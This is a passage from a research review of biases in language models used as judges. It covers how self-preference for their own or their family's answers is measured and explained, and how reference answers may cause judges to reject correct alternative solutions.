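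Lee and colleagues tested whether the judges gave high scores only because they could not decline to score. They let three of the judges answer "not applicable", and these judges did so for 7 to 26% of the samples. The remaining scores showed much the same neglect.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* reports a related fault: judges often favour a more informative answer that clearly contradicts the image, even when they can recognise the contradiction. Instructions can help. When Lee and colleagues told judges to inspect the question, image and answer separately before scoring, the overall reliability score rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically for judging.

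## How strongly do judges favour their own answers?

Judges tend to rank their own answers higher than other judges rank the same answers, and several current models do so strongly. Researchers disagree about how much of this is bias. Some studies find large effects, but another concludes that about nine-tenths of the self-preference in earlier experiments is unrelated to who wrote the answer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things in different models.

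### Why self-preference is hard to measure

A judge may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, but many papers define self-preference without accounting for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), for example, describes it as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. By that description, a fair judge that also writes the best answers would look strongly biased.

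*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simple measure of bias can be badly misleading. The study used one judge from each of four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts. No judge saw its own model's text, so the study concerns preference for a family. The simple measure is how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others. By this measure, Qwen has a bias of 16 percentage points and Yi has none. But Qwen also wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the measure mostly reflects answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95.

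Self-preference can be measured by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. Yi's answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges, a bias of 7.6 percentage points. Qwen's bias was the same size, with its answers receiving 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. Llama had the smallest bias, at 3.4 points, and Gemma the largest, at 8.4.

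### How researchers control for quality

One approach uses tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They then looked at the questions where only one of the two answers was correct.

When strong judges preferred their own answers, they were usually right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own mathematics solution, it was the correct one 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose that only the judge's answer is right on 90 questions, and only the other answer is right on 10. If the judge picks its own answer on 88 of the 90 and on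 8 of the 10, then it is correct in 92% of the cases where it picks its own answer (88 of 96), but it also picks its own answer on 80% of the questions it got wrong.

This approach assumes that a judge's vote for its own wrong answer is a sign of bias, but the judge may vote that way because it can't solve the problem. The results may also not apply to essays or advice, which have no single correct answer.

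For open-ended tasks, researchers can use outside judges as the standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the rate at which a judge picks its own answers and subtracts the rate at which "gold" judges, which wrote neither answer, pick those same answers. This works only if the gold judges assess quality well and have different tastes from the judge under test. If they all like the same style, the subtraction removes their shared bias from the result. A fair judge will also look biased if it writes in a style that the gold judges dislike for no good reason.

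In a third approach, the researcher keeps the same judge but replaces the judge's own answer with an equally bad one from another model, then checks whether the judge's support falls. Finding an equally bad answer is difficult.

### Eight current models rank medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a large effect in current models. Eight models each answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without names. It also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness.

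Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Suppose a model ranks its own answer 2nd, and the other seven judges rank it 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 5th. Their average is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 places. A positive figure means the model favours its own answer.

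The ranks in the table follow from the published win rates and biases. The score bias is the same comparison using the scores from 0 to 5.

| Judge | Its rank for its own answer | Average rank from the others | Answer Rank Bias | Score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
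| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. This slightly overstates how far each judge promotes its own answer, because the other judges push that answer down when they promote theirs. If each judge moves its own answer up by d places compared with a fair ranking, it pushes the other seven down by an average of d/7 each. The measured bias of 1.22 is therefore d + d/7, which makes d about 1.07. The same correction reduces the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues found among four families from 6.7 percentage points to 5.0.

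Differences between the judges need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer first almost every time, and the others ranked that answer 2nd on average, so there was little room for its bias to be larger. The bias of the two Qwen models may be overstated, because a judge that ranks partly at random will move a weak answer up towards the middle, whoever wrote it. This could account for the small bias of Qwen3.8-27B. It can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges put Sol's answers close to the middle of the list, where random ranking would leave them.

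Ranks are a better guide to self-preference here than raw scores, which also depend on how strictly a judge marks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher, probably because it marks every answer strictly.

The result held up under several changes to the test:

- Without the five criteria, the average bias on 100 of the questions was 1.26 places.
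- On 200 questions, revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15.
- The bias appeared in every medical specialty, from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce.
- In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation.

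Models also favour answers from their own family. For each family's answers, the average rank from its two judges was 1.27 places better than the average from the other six. Ansari and colleagues caution that this includes each answer's own author, so it doesn't show whether the other model in the family is biased too. But that bias can be estimated by also using the 1.22-place gap between the author's ranking and the average of the other seven judges. Let x be how much higher the author ranks an answer than the six unrelated judges do, and y the same for the other model in its family. Then (x + y)/2 = 1.27 and x − y/7 = 1.22, so x is about 1.4 and y about 1.2. On this estimate, a related model favours an answer nearly as much as its author does, and most of the apparent self-preference is a preference for the family.

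The main weakness is that no physicians have yet rated the answers, so a model that rates its own answer higher than the other models do may be correct. That can't explain the whole result, because the eight models can't all be correct about their own answers. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judging condition ran only once.

### Yes-or-no criteria do not remove the bias

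A judge might favour its own answers less if it only had to decide whether an answer meets a precise criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve judges and two benchmarks on which a program can check every criterion. The criteria were instructions such as "no commas" in IFEval, and the tests that code must pass in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems.

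They counted how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that an answer had failed. Their measure is a ratio:

Ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 1 if the judge is equally lenient with itself and other models.

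On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Most of these ratios were between 1.2 and 2.2, but GPT-oss-120B's was 6.0 and GPT-5's was 20. On IFEval, eleven ratios were above 1, but most were so close to 1 that only two were statistically significant.

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large partly because its denominator is tiny. GPT-5 was right about 97% of all the LiveCodeBench criteria, so it very rarely passed other models' faulty code. It also writes strong code, so its mistakes may be unusually hard to spot. To test this explanation, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately the twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among the hardest answers to judge, so general difficulty does not explain it. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in that group, so the evidence of self-preference is weaker for that model.

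The same study also used HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose criteria often require judgement, with the majority verdict of five judges as the standard. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100 and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. A gap of 4 or 5 points could change the order of leading models. But both Llama judges and both Claude judges were less likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, though for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the difference was within the margin of error.

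Yes-or-no criteria seem to reduce self-preference compared with pairwise comparison, which produced a much stronger bias on IFEval, but they were not clearly better than direct scoring.

### Are more capable judges fairer?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between ability and fairness in 20 models. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first scored every model's answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

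Bias is measured as the share of pairs in which a model picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline. For the baseline, the model judges pairs of equally good answers by other models, with one answer in each pair named in advance as the target. The baseline is the share of these pairs in which the model picks the target both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs and the target in 43%, for a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19% and the target in 42%, for a bias of −0.23.

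Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. However, seven models couldn't reliably recognise even a clearly better answer, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' by more than 0.08, and three were in between. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its ability to recognise good ones predicted how fair it was.

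The direction of these biases is uncertain. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, so many pairs of answers scored within 0.25 points of each other were probably not equally good. A negative bias for Claude could mean that the scoring models overrated its answers.

The baseline also fails to remove general preferences, such as for a certain style, though Yang and colleagues expect it to. They count each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target. A judge that always prefers answers with lists will therefore pick the target in half of these cases, just like a consistent judge with no such preference. The baseline corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but a judge that prefers lists and writes them will still appear to favour itself.

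Judges of image captions show a similar spread. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve vision-language models describe 4,500 images and score their own and one another's captions, producing 1.3 million scores. They put each judge's scores on a common scale, then measured how many standard deviations higher each model scored its own captions than the average judge did.

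All twelve models rated their own captions above that average, with or without human-written captions for reference. With references, the figure ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The maximum possible with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B was almost the only judge to rate its captions so highly. The figure does not show how many points higher its rating was.

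Of the two leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o had one of the lowest figures (0.55) and Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the highest (2.64). In one caption, Gemini described stacks of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It gave this caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their usual level.

Greater ability does not make a judge fair, and on tasks with checkable answers it may make the judge less fair. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong, especially in mathematics and factual knowledge.

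### The case that most of it is an artefact

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, question whether models vote for their own wrong answers because they wrote them. A model that can't solve a problem often can't tell a right solution from a wrong one. It may then vote for its own wrong answer by chance or because the answer looks plausible, and it might vote for another model's wrong answer just as often.

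They tested this by giving each vote a control:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's. In mathematics, this means that the judge was wrong and the rival was right.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model whose answer to this question also lost to the rival's, and show the judge that answer in place of its own.
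4. Subtract the probability that the judge votes for this control answer from the probability in step 2.

If several models failed on the question, the researchers average their results. The remainder after the subtraction is the extra support that the judge gives an answer because the judge wrote it.

On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions a probability of 54% and other models' wrong solutions about 34%, a difference of 20 percentage points. On a reading comprehension test, Llama-3.1-8B slightly favoured other models' wrong answers, giving them 41% and its own 34%.

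Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 pairs from four earlier sets of experiments, including those of Chen and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface*. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one.

The 10.4% is a share of the total probability that a judge votes for its own worse answer. A judge that tossed a coin would have a "self-preference" of 50% by this count without being biased towards itself. It is right to control for this, but a small share of such a large total can still be a sizeable bias.

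The figure also doesn't show how widely judges differ. It matches the average of the published reductions for the 50 experiments other than news summaries, in which judges that prefer other models' mistakes offset judges that prefer their own. The largest judges kept much more of their bias. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 10 to 20 points of extra support in all three subjects. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own 23 points in factual knowledge and 9 in programming, but showed no bias in mathematics.

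The control answers may not always be as bad as the judge's own, especially where no program can check them. GPT-4 gave its own weaker news summaries about 20 points less support than the controls, but this may not mean it dislikes its own writing. The controls came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's while still losing to the rival's. Across all the experiments, though, judges and the models that supplied their controls had similar win rates, and leaving out controls from the judge's own family made little difference.

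### How far do the results conflict?

Much of the disagreement between the results disappears when they are put on the same scale. The table shows how many percentage points of extra support an answer gets in pairwise comparisons because of who is judging it, or because the judge wrote it. In the medical rankings, moving up one place means winning one more of seven comparisons, so 1.07 places is about 15 points.

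| Study | What the researchers changed | Judges | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | The answer, with the same judge | Mostly open models of 2024 | about 5 |
| Awuni and colleagues | The judge, with the same answer | Open models of 2024 | about 5 |
| Ansari and colleagues | The judge, with the same answer | Current models | about 15 |

The first figure is a plain average over the same 50 experiments, and the other two include the correction for judges that all favour themselves. The comparison is rough, because the first study covers only answers that deserved to lose and the second measures preference for a model family. Still, the two methods give similar results for similar models. The papers interpret these results differently, one as evidence that most self-preference is an artefact and the other as a bias in every family.

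The larger effect in current models could have several causes. The models are newer, and earlier results suggest that stronger judges favour their own answers more. Medical advice also leaves more room for differences of opinion than mathematics problems do. A model that prefers brief answers will write briefly and rank brief answers highly, which gives it a positive Answer Rank Bias even if it can't identify its own answer. No study has run the control test on the judges of 2026, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

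Uncertainty, the main explanation Roytburg and colleagues propose, explains the medical results poorly. If judges ranked answers at random when uncertain, they would move strong answers down as well as weak ones up. These shifts should roughly cancel across the eight models, leaving an average bias close to zero.

### Should shared mistakes count as self-preference?

The remaining disagreement is about what self-preference means. Suppose a judge gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong. It can't grade answers to those 10, so it accepts half of the wrong ones, whoever wrote them. It grades the other 90 questions perfectly. Another model also gets 10 questions wrong, but they are all questions the judge got right. The judge accepts 5 of its own mistakes and none of the other model's.

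The control test shows no bias here, because the judge treats all wrong answers to the same question alike, including its own. The ratio Pombal and colleagues use shows extreme bias, because it compares mistakes across all questions. Sorting the questions by general difficulty doesn't remove the problem, since these 10 questions may be hard only for this judge. Something like this could explain GPT-5's ratio of 20.

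Both answers are correct, but they serve different purposes. The control test is the right one for finding out whether models recognise or reward their own writing, where shared mistakes should not count. Those mistakes should count when someone uses a judge to rank models, because the judge in the example gives itself 5 undeserved points and its ranking is wrong whatever the reason. Its errors come from limited ability, but they have the effect of a bias because they consistently favour one author.

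Shared mistakes could also inflate the result of the control test. A judge that calculates the answer as 12 will favour its own solution over a control that gives 15 simply because its own has the answer it expects. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only controls with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, eight of the eleven judges gave their own answers no extra support. The other three, all among the largest, still favoured their own answers over the controls, Llama-3.3-70B by about 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by about 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by about 8. Agreement with the conclusion can't explain these differences, so something in how the answers were written must have influenced the judges.

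## Why would a judge favour its own answers?

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises its own writing, scores familiar text higher, shares training with the model that wrote the answer, or reacts to a label naming the author. More than one of these explanations can be true, and they are hard to separate because a model's own text is recognisable, familiar and a product of the same training.

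### Do judges recognise their own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with one from another model or a person, and judged separately which was better and which it had written. They use "self-recognition" to mean only that a model can pick out its own text, not that it has a concept of itself.

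GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one collection of articles had the same effect when the models were tested on the other.

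Training could have changed the models in other ways, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, picking the one with more vowels, or always answering "1". These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers conclude that simple side effects of training do not explain it.

The line has another possible explanation. The tasks all had much the same format, with two summaries and a choice between "1" and "2". A model that has learned to pick its own summary may keep doing so when asked which one is better. A model trained to pick the longer summary may likewise pick it in answer to either question, which would give it equal scores for recognition and preference. A model that always answers "1" scores 50% on both. These models would all lie on one line even if recognition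 had no influence on preference.

Results for individual summaries don't show clearly whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's confidence that it wrote a summary and its preference for that summary. On one of the two collections, this correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.74 when GPT-3.5 learned to recognise its own text, but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 when Llama 2 did. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot prove that recognition causes preference, and suggest paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference disappears.

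A judge might also favour its own answers without recognising them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that a judge implicitly answers the question itself and compares the result with the answer it is judging. Two runs of the same model tend to agree. The control test by Roytburg and colleagues suggests that shared opinions explain much of a judge's preference for its own wrong answers, but not all of it.

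The medical study gives another reason to doubt that judges need to identify the author to favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues told the judges not to infer which model had written an answer, and all eight still favoured their own. However, the judges may have inferred the author anyway.

### Do judges prefer text that is familiar to them?

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a given text. If a text has n words and the model gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

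Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model reads "Plants need more light" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.16. Their product is 0.0016, so the perplexity is 0.0016^(−1/4) = 5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. If the last word is instead "photons", with a probability of 0.01, the product drops to 0.0001 and the perplexity rises to 10.

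A model tends to choose words to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers for this reason. They calculated the perplexity of both answers in pairs from Chatbot Arena for each of six open models. They then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the models' choices with the human votes.

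Most of the models favoured the answer that was more predictable to them (the one with lower perplexity), and four did so clearly more than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six models, an answer was about equally likely to win at a given difference in perplexity whether or not the judge had written it, so authorship seemed to have no additional effect.

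This is a correlation, and it does not include GPT-4, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain its perplexities. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges in the study. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues later added newer Llama models and found that these also favoured predictable text, but the collection contained no human votes on those models' own answers, so this does not test self-preference.

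Low perplexity may also accompany another quality that the judge prefers. In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that as a language model it cannot see physical objects before listing some, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lists them straight away. People preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. It may have done so because the disclaimer was familiar, or because it had learned in training that a good answer needs one. In the second case, the same standard shapes both how the model writes and how it judges, and low perplexity is a by-product. Rewording answers to make them less predictable, while keeping their content and quality the same, would help to separate these explanations.

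### Shared families and shared training data

Developers often train a new model on text written by an existing one. If the existing model, or one closely related to it, then judges the new model, it may favour answers that resemble its own. Dawei Li and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025). Awuni and colleagues summarise it as arising when the judge overlaps with the source of the synthetic training data. The judge and the new model can come from different developers, so barring a judge from scoring models in its own family does not rule out the problem.

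Awuni and colleagues measured a family preference in judges that never saw their own text, so recognising one's own writing, in the strict sense, can't explain it.

A judge might favour its own answers because they are more familiar to it. The researchers measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is related to the verdict when the others stay the same. Belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by about 35% when the regression left out predictability, and by about 12% when it included predictability. The family coefficient, which is on a logarithmic scale, fell by 61%, from 0.299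 to 0.116.

The result shows that family and familiarity overlap heavily, and that some family preference remains after allowing for familiarity as measured here. This does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because adding a variable to this type of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. Shared training could also make an answer both easier to predict and more in line with the judge's standards, without one causing the other.

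The quality of the answers is a less likely explanation. If judges favoured their own families because those answers were better in ways people notice, adding human choices to the regression should have lowered the family coefficient. For 248 pairs on which two human annotators agreed, it left the coefficient almost unchanged (from 0.370 to 0.382). The annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they labelled, though, so people may miss differences that matter. A general measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict the verdicts, but it may not capture habits such as using lists or hedging claims.

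Related models may share opinions as well as style. The Decoder reports on research that used a measure called CAPA to calculate how similar two models' errors are, after allowing for chance agreement. Judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own, which fits the commenter's explanation.

### A task without a writing style

If style reveals the author, removing it should help to show what else drives self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) had ten models choose from a fixed pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20 constraints it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times, producing 300 selections in total. The same ten models then scored these selections, without any stories being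 written.

All the wording came from the pool, so a model could be identified by its choices but not by its prose. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar others identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The judges scored each selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, how much its elements depended on one another, and whether it offered a story worth telling. Every judge scored every selection three times without knowing who had made it. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the others' selections, but this comparison doesn't account for differences in quality. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored its own selections 1.09 points higher, but nearly all the other judges also rated them among the best.

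Chae and colleagues therefore estimated self-preference while accounting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. With all ten judges, a self-preference of 0.18 points remained. But Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 hardly distinguished good selections from bad, since at least 81% of each one's ratings on each quality fell on two neighbouring scores. Such a judge can appear to favour itself just because it doesn't mark down its own weak work. Without these two, the estimate was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

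The result is less clear when the analysis includes all ten judges and lets each have its own level of self-preference. The average is again 0.18, but the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.44, which is compatible with either no self-preference or a fairly large one. The judges also differed considerably. There is no good evidence of a bias common to all of them in this task, though some individual judges may have one.

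The blind result is what we would expect if familiar wording causes self-preference, because the preference disappeared once differences in wording were removed. Chae and colleagues see the result as evidence against familiarity, because each model's habitual choices should have been familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues were concerned with the predictability of words, and here all the models drew their words from the same pool.

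### What changes when the prompt says "your own"

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with others that the judge had scored almost equally. They found 40 pairs per judge and showed every selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

The true source of a selection had almost no effect on its score. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Those attributed to another model averaged 4.48 when the label was true and 4.50 when it was false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own, rather than another model's, raised scores by about 0.43 points, and the label's effect was significant for all four qualities.

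The table shows how much each judge's average score moved from its blind score under each label. The first column of figures is the gap in blind scores between a judge's own selections and the others, not adjusted for quality.

| Judge | Own minus others, blind | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
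| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, including the two that had rated their own work clearly lower when judging blind. On average, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label took away 0.28.

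Part of the penalty for the second label may come from a general bias against machine-made work. Only that label mentions a language model, and Marioriyad and colleagues had already found that judges rate text lower when a label attributes it to a language model instead of a person. Adding a label such as "a person's selection" would show how much of the effect depends on the contrast between self and other.

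The label effect also appeared with complete texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote them all in a uniform style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. As a share of the scale, the overall effect was about a third of the 0.43 points found for story constraints on a seven-point scale, so a developer shouldn't assume that the larger effect is typical.

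Judges rarely see labels identifying who wrote an answer in a benchmark that hides the authors. Such labels are more likely in self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises its own draft and the prompt often identifies who wrote it.

### Why real model names had a different effect

In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues showed judges the name of the model behind every answer, and self-preference fell slightly instead of rising. This seems to contradict the results above, but unlike a judge told that an answer is "your own", a judge shown the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" must also know that it is GPT-5.6 Sol. The study's instructions cast the judge as an expert US physician.

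A model's reputation can also affect the scores given under its name. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial judges scored blog posts under true and false model names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model was judging. Claude therefore appeared to be biased towards itself and Gemini against itself, although both results may only reflect a view of the two brands that the judges had in common.

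A shared reputation cannot produce self-preference in the medical study, because if all the judges move Claude's answer up one place, Claude's Answer Rank Bias stays the same. Reputations could even explain the small drop, though a drop that small needs no elaborate explanation. Judges that rely on the same reputations will produce more similar rankings, so a judge's ranking of its own answer will tend to differ less from the other judges' rankings of it.

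Earlier evidence on labels is mixed too. Panickssery and colleagues put true and swapped source labels on pairs of summaries. On one collection of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2.

### Does a judge's character matter?

Training gives a model a character, meaning stable dispositions and values, and a judge might favour answers that express a character like its own. Garg (2026) tested this in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, using language models trained to have different characters. The judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own model family. Judges were no better at recognising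 the character of a story's author when it came from their own family.

A judge's character thus seems to affect its general taste more than its preference for similar authors. This agrees with *Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026), which found that each judge is consistent in its own judgements but that different judges disagree. Differences in taste produced little self-preference in Garg's stories, but they could matter more in medical advice, where a cautious model may both write warnings and favour answers that contain them.

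### Which explanations rest on experiments?

Labels saying who wrote an answer are the best-supported explanation, because the researchers tested them by changing only the label. But they can't explain the large self-preference in the medical rankings, since the judges saw no names in the main test.

Self-recognition has some experimental support, because training that changed it also changed self-preference. However, the training may have taught the models to choose their own text whatever the question. Two groups of researchers, using different models, found a correlation that supports the familiarity explanation, but neither changed how predictable an answer was to see whether the verdict changed. Family preference is well established among the four families of open models, but its cause is unclear. It could come from familiar wording, shared opinions or common training data.

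Character makes judges differ, but Garg's experiment gives little reason to think it causes much self-preference. When judges aren't told who wrote each answer, the most plausible explanation for self-preference is that a model's training shapes both how it answers and what it counts as a good answer, and that the two tend to match. This would explain why related models favour one another and why predictable text does well, even if the judge doesn't know whose answer it is reading. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

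## Does a reference answer make a judge reject other correct solutions?

A reference answer can make a judge reject a correct solution, but there is little evidence that this happens often. Most studies find that references make judges more accurate. The best-documented related harm is that judges overrate weak answers edited to resemble the reference.

### Why judges receive references and rubrics

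A judge that has a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself, something GPT-4 often failed to do when judging in 2023. Competition proofs also earn partial credit, usually on a scale of 0 to 7 points, so developers often add a marking scheme that assigns points to each step.

Stories and role-play have no correct answer, so the reference is an example of good work, such as a highly ranked story, or the original dialogue when a model plays a character from a novel. The rubric lists qualities to look for, such as a consistent plot.

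### A correct proof by another method

Suppose the task is to prove that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) for positive numbers a and b. The reference solution is algebraic. A square cannot be negative, so (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. Expanding this gives a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0, which rearranges to the result.

A student instead draws a semicircle whose diameter is made up of two segments with lengths a and b, then draws a vertical line from the point where they meet to the arc. By similar triangles, the height h of this line satisfies h/a = b/h, so h = √(ab). No point on the arc is higher than the radius, (a + b)/2, so √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

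A judge with solution fixation takes off points because the geometric proof lacks the square and its expansion that appear in the reference. To conclude that the reference caused the deduction, we also need to know that the same judge accepts the proof when it isn't shown the reference. A judge that rejects the proof either way may be unable to evaluate the geometry.

Developers of proof graders anticipate that a judge may reject correct solutions that differ from the reference. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) warns that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution, and one in *QED-Nano* (2026) calls it an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity". The prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instructs the judge to match the steps of a valid alternative to equivalent items in the marking scheme.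 These prompts do not show how often judges would reject correct alternatives without such instructions.

### How ComplexEval edits answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, named solution fixation and built a benchmark, ComplexEval, to measure it and four related biases.

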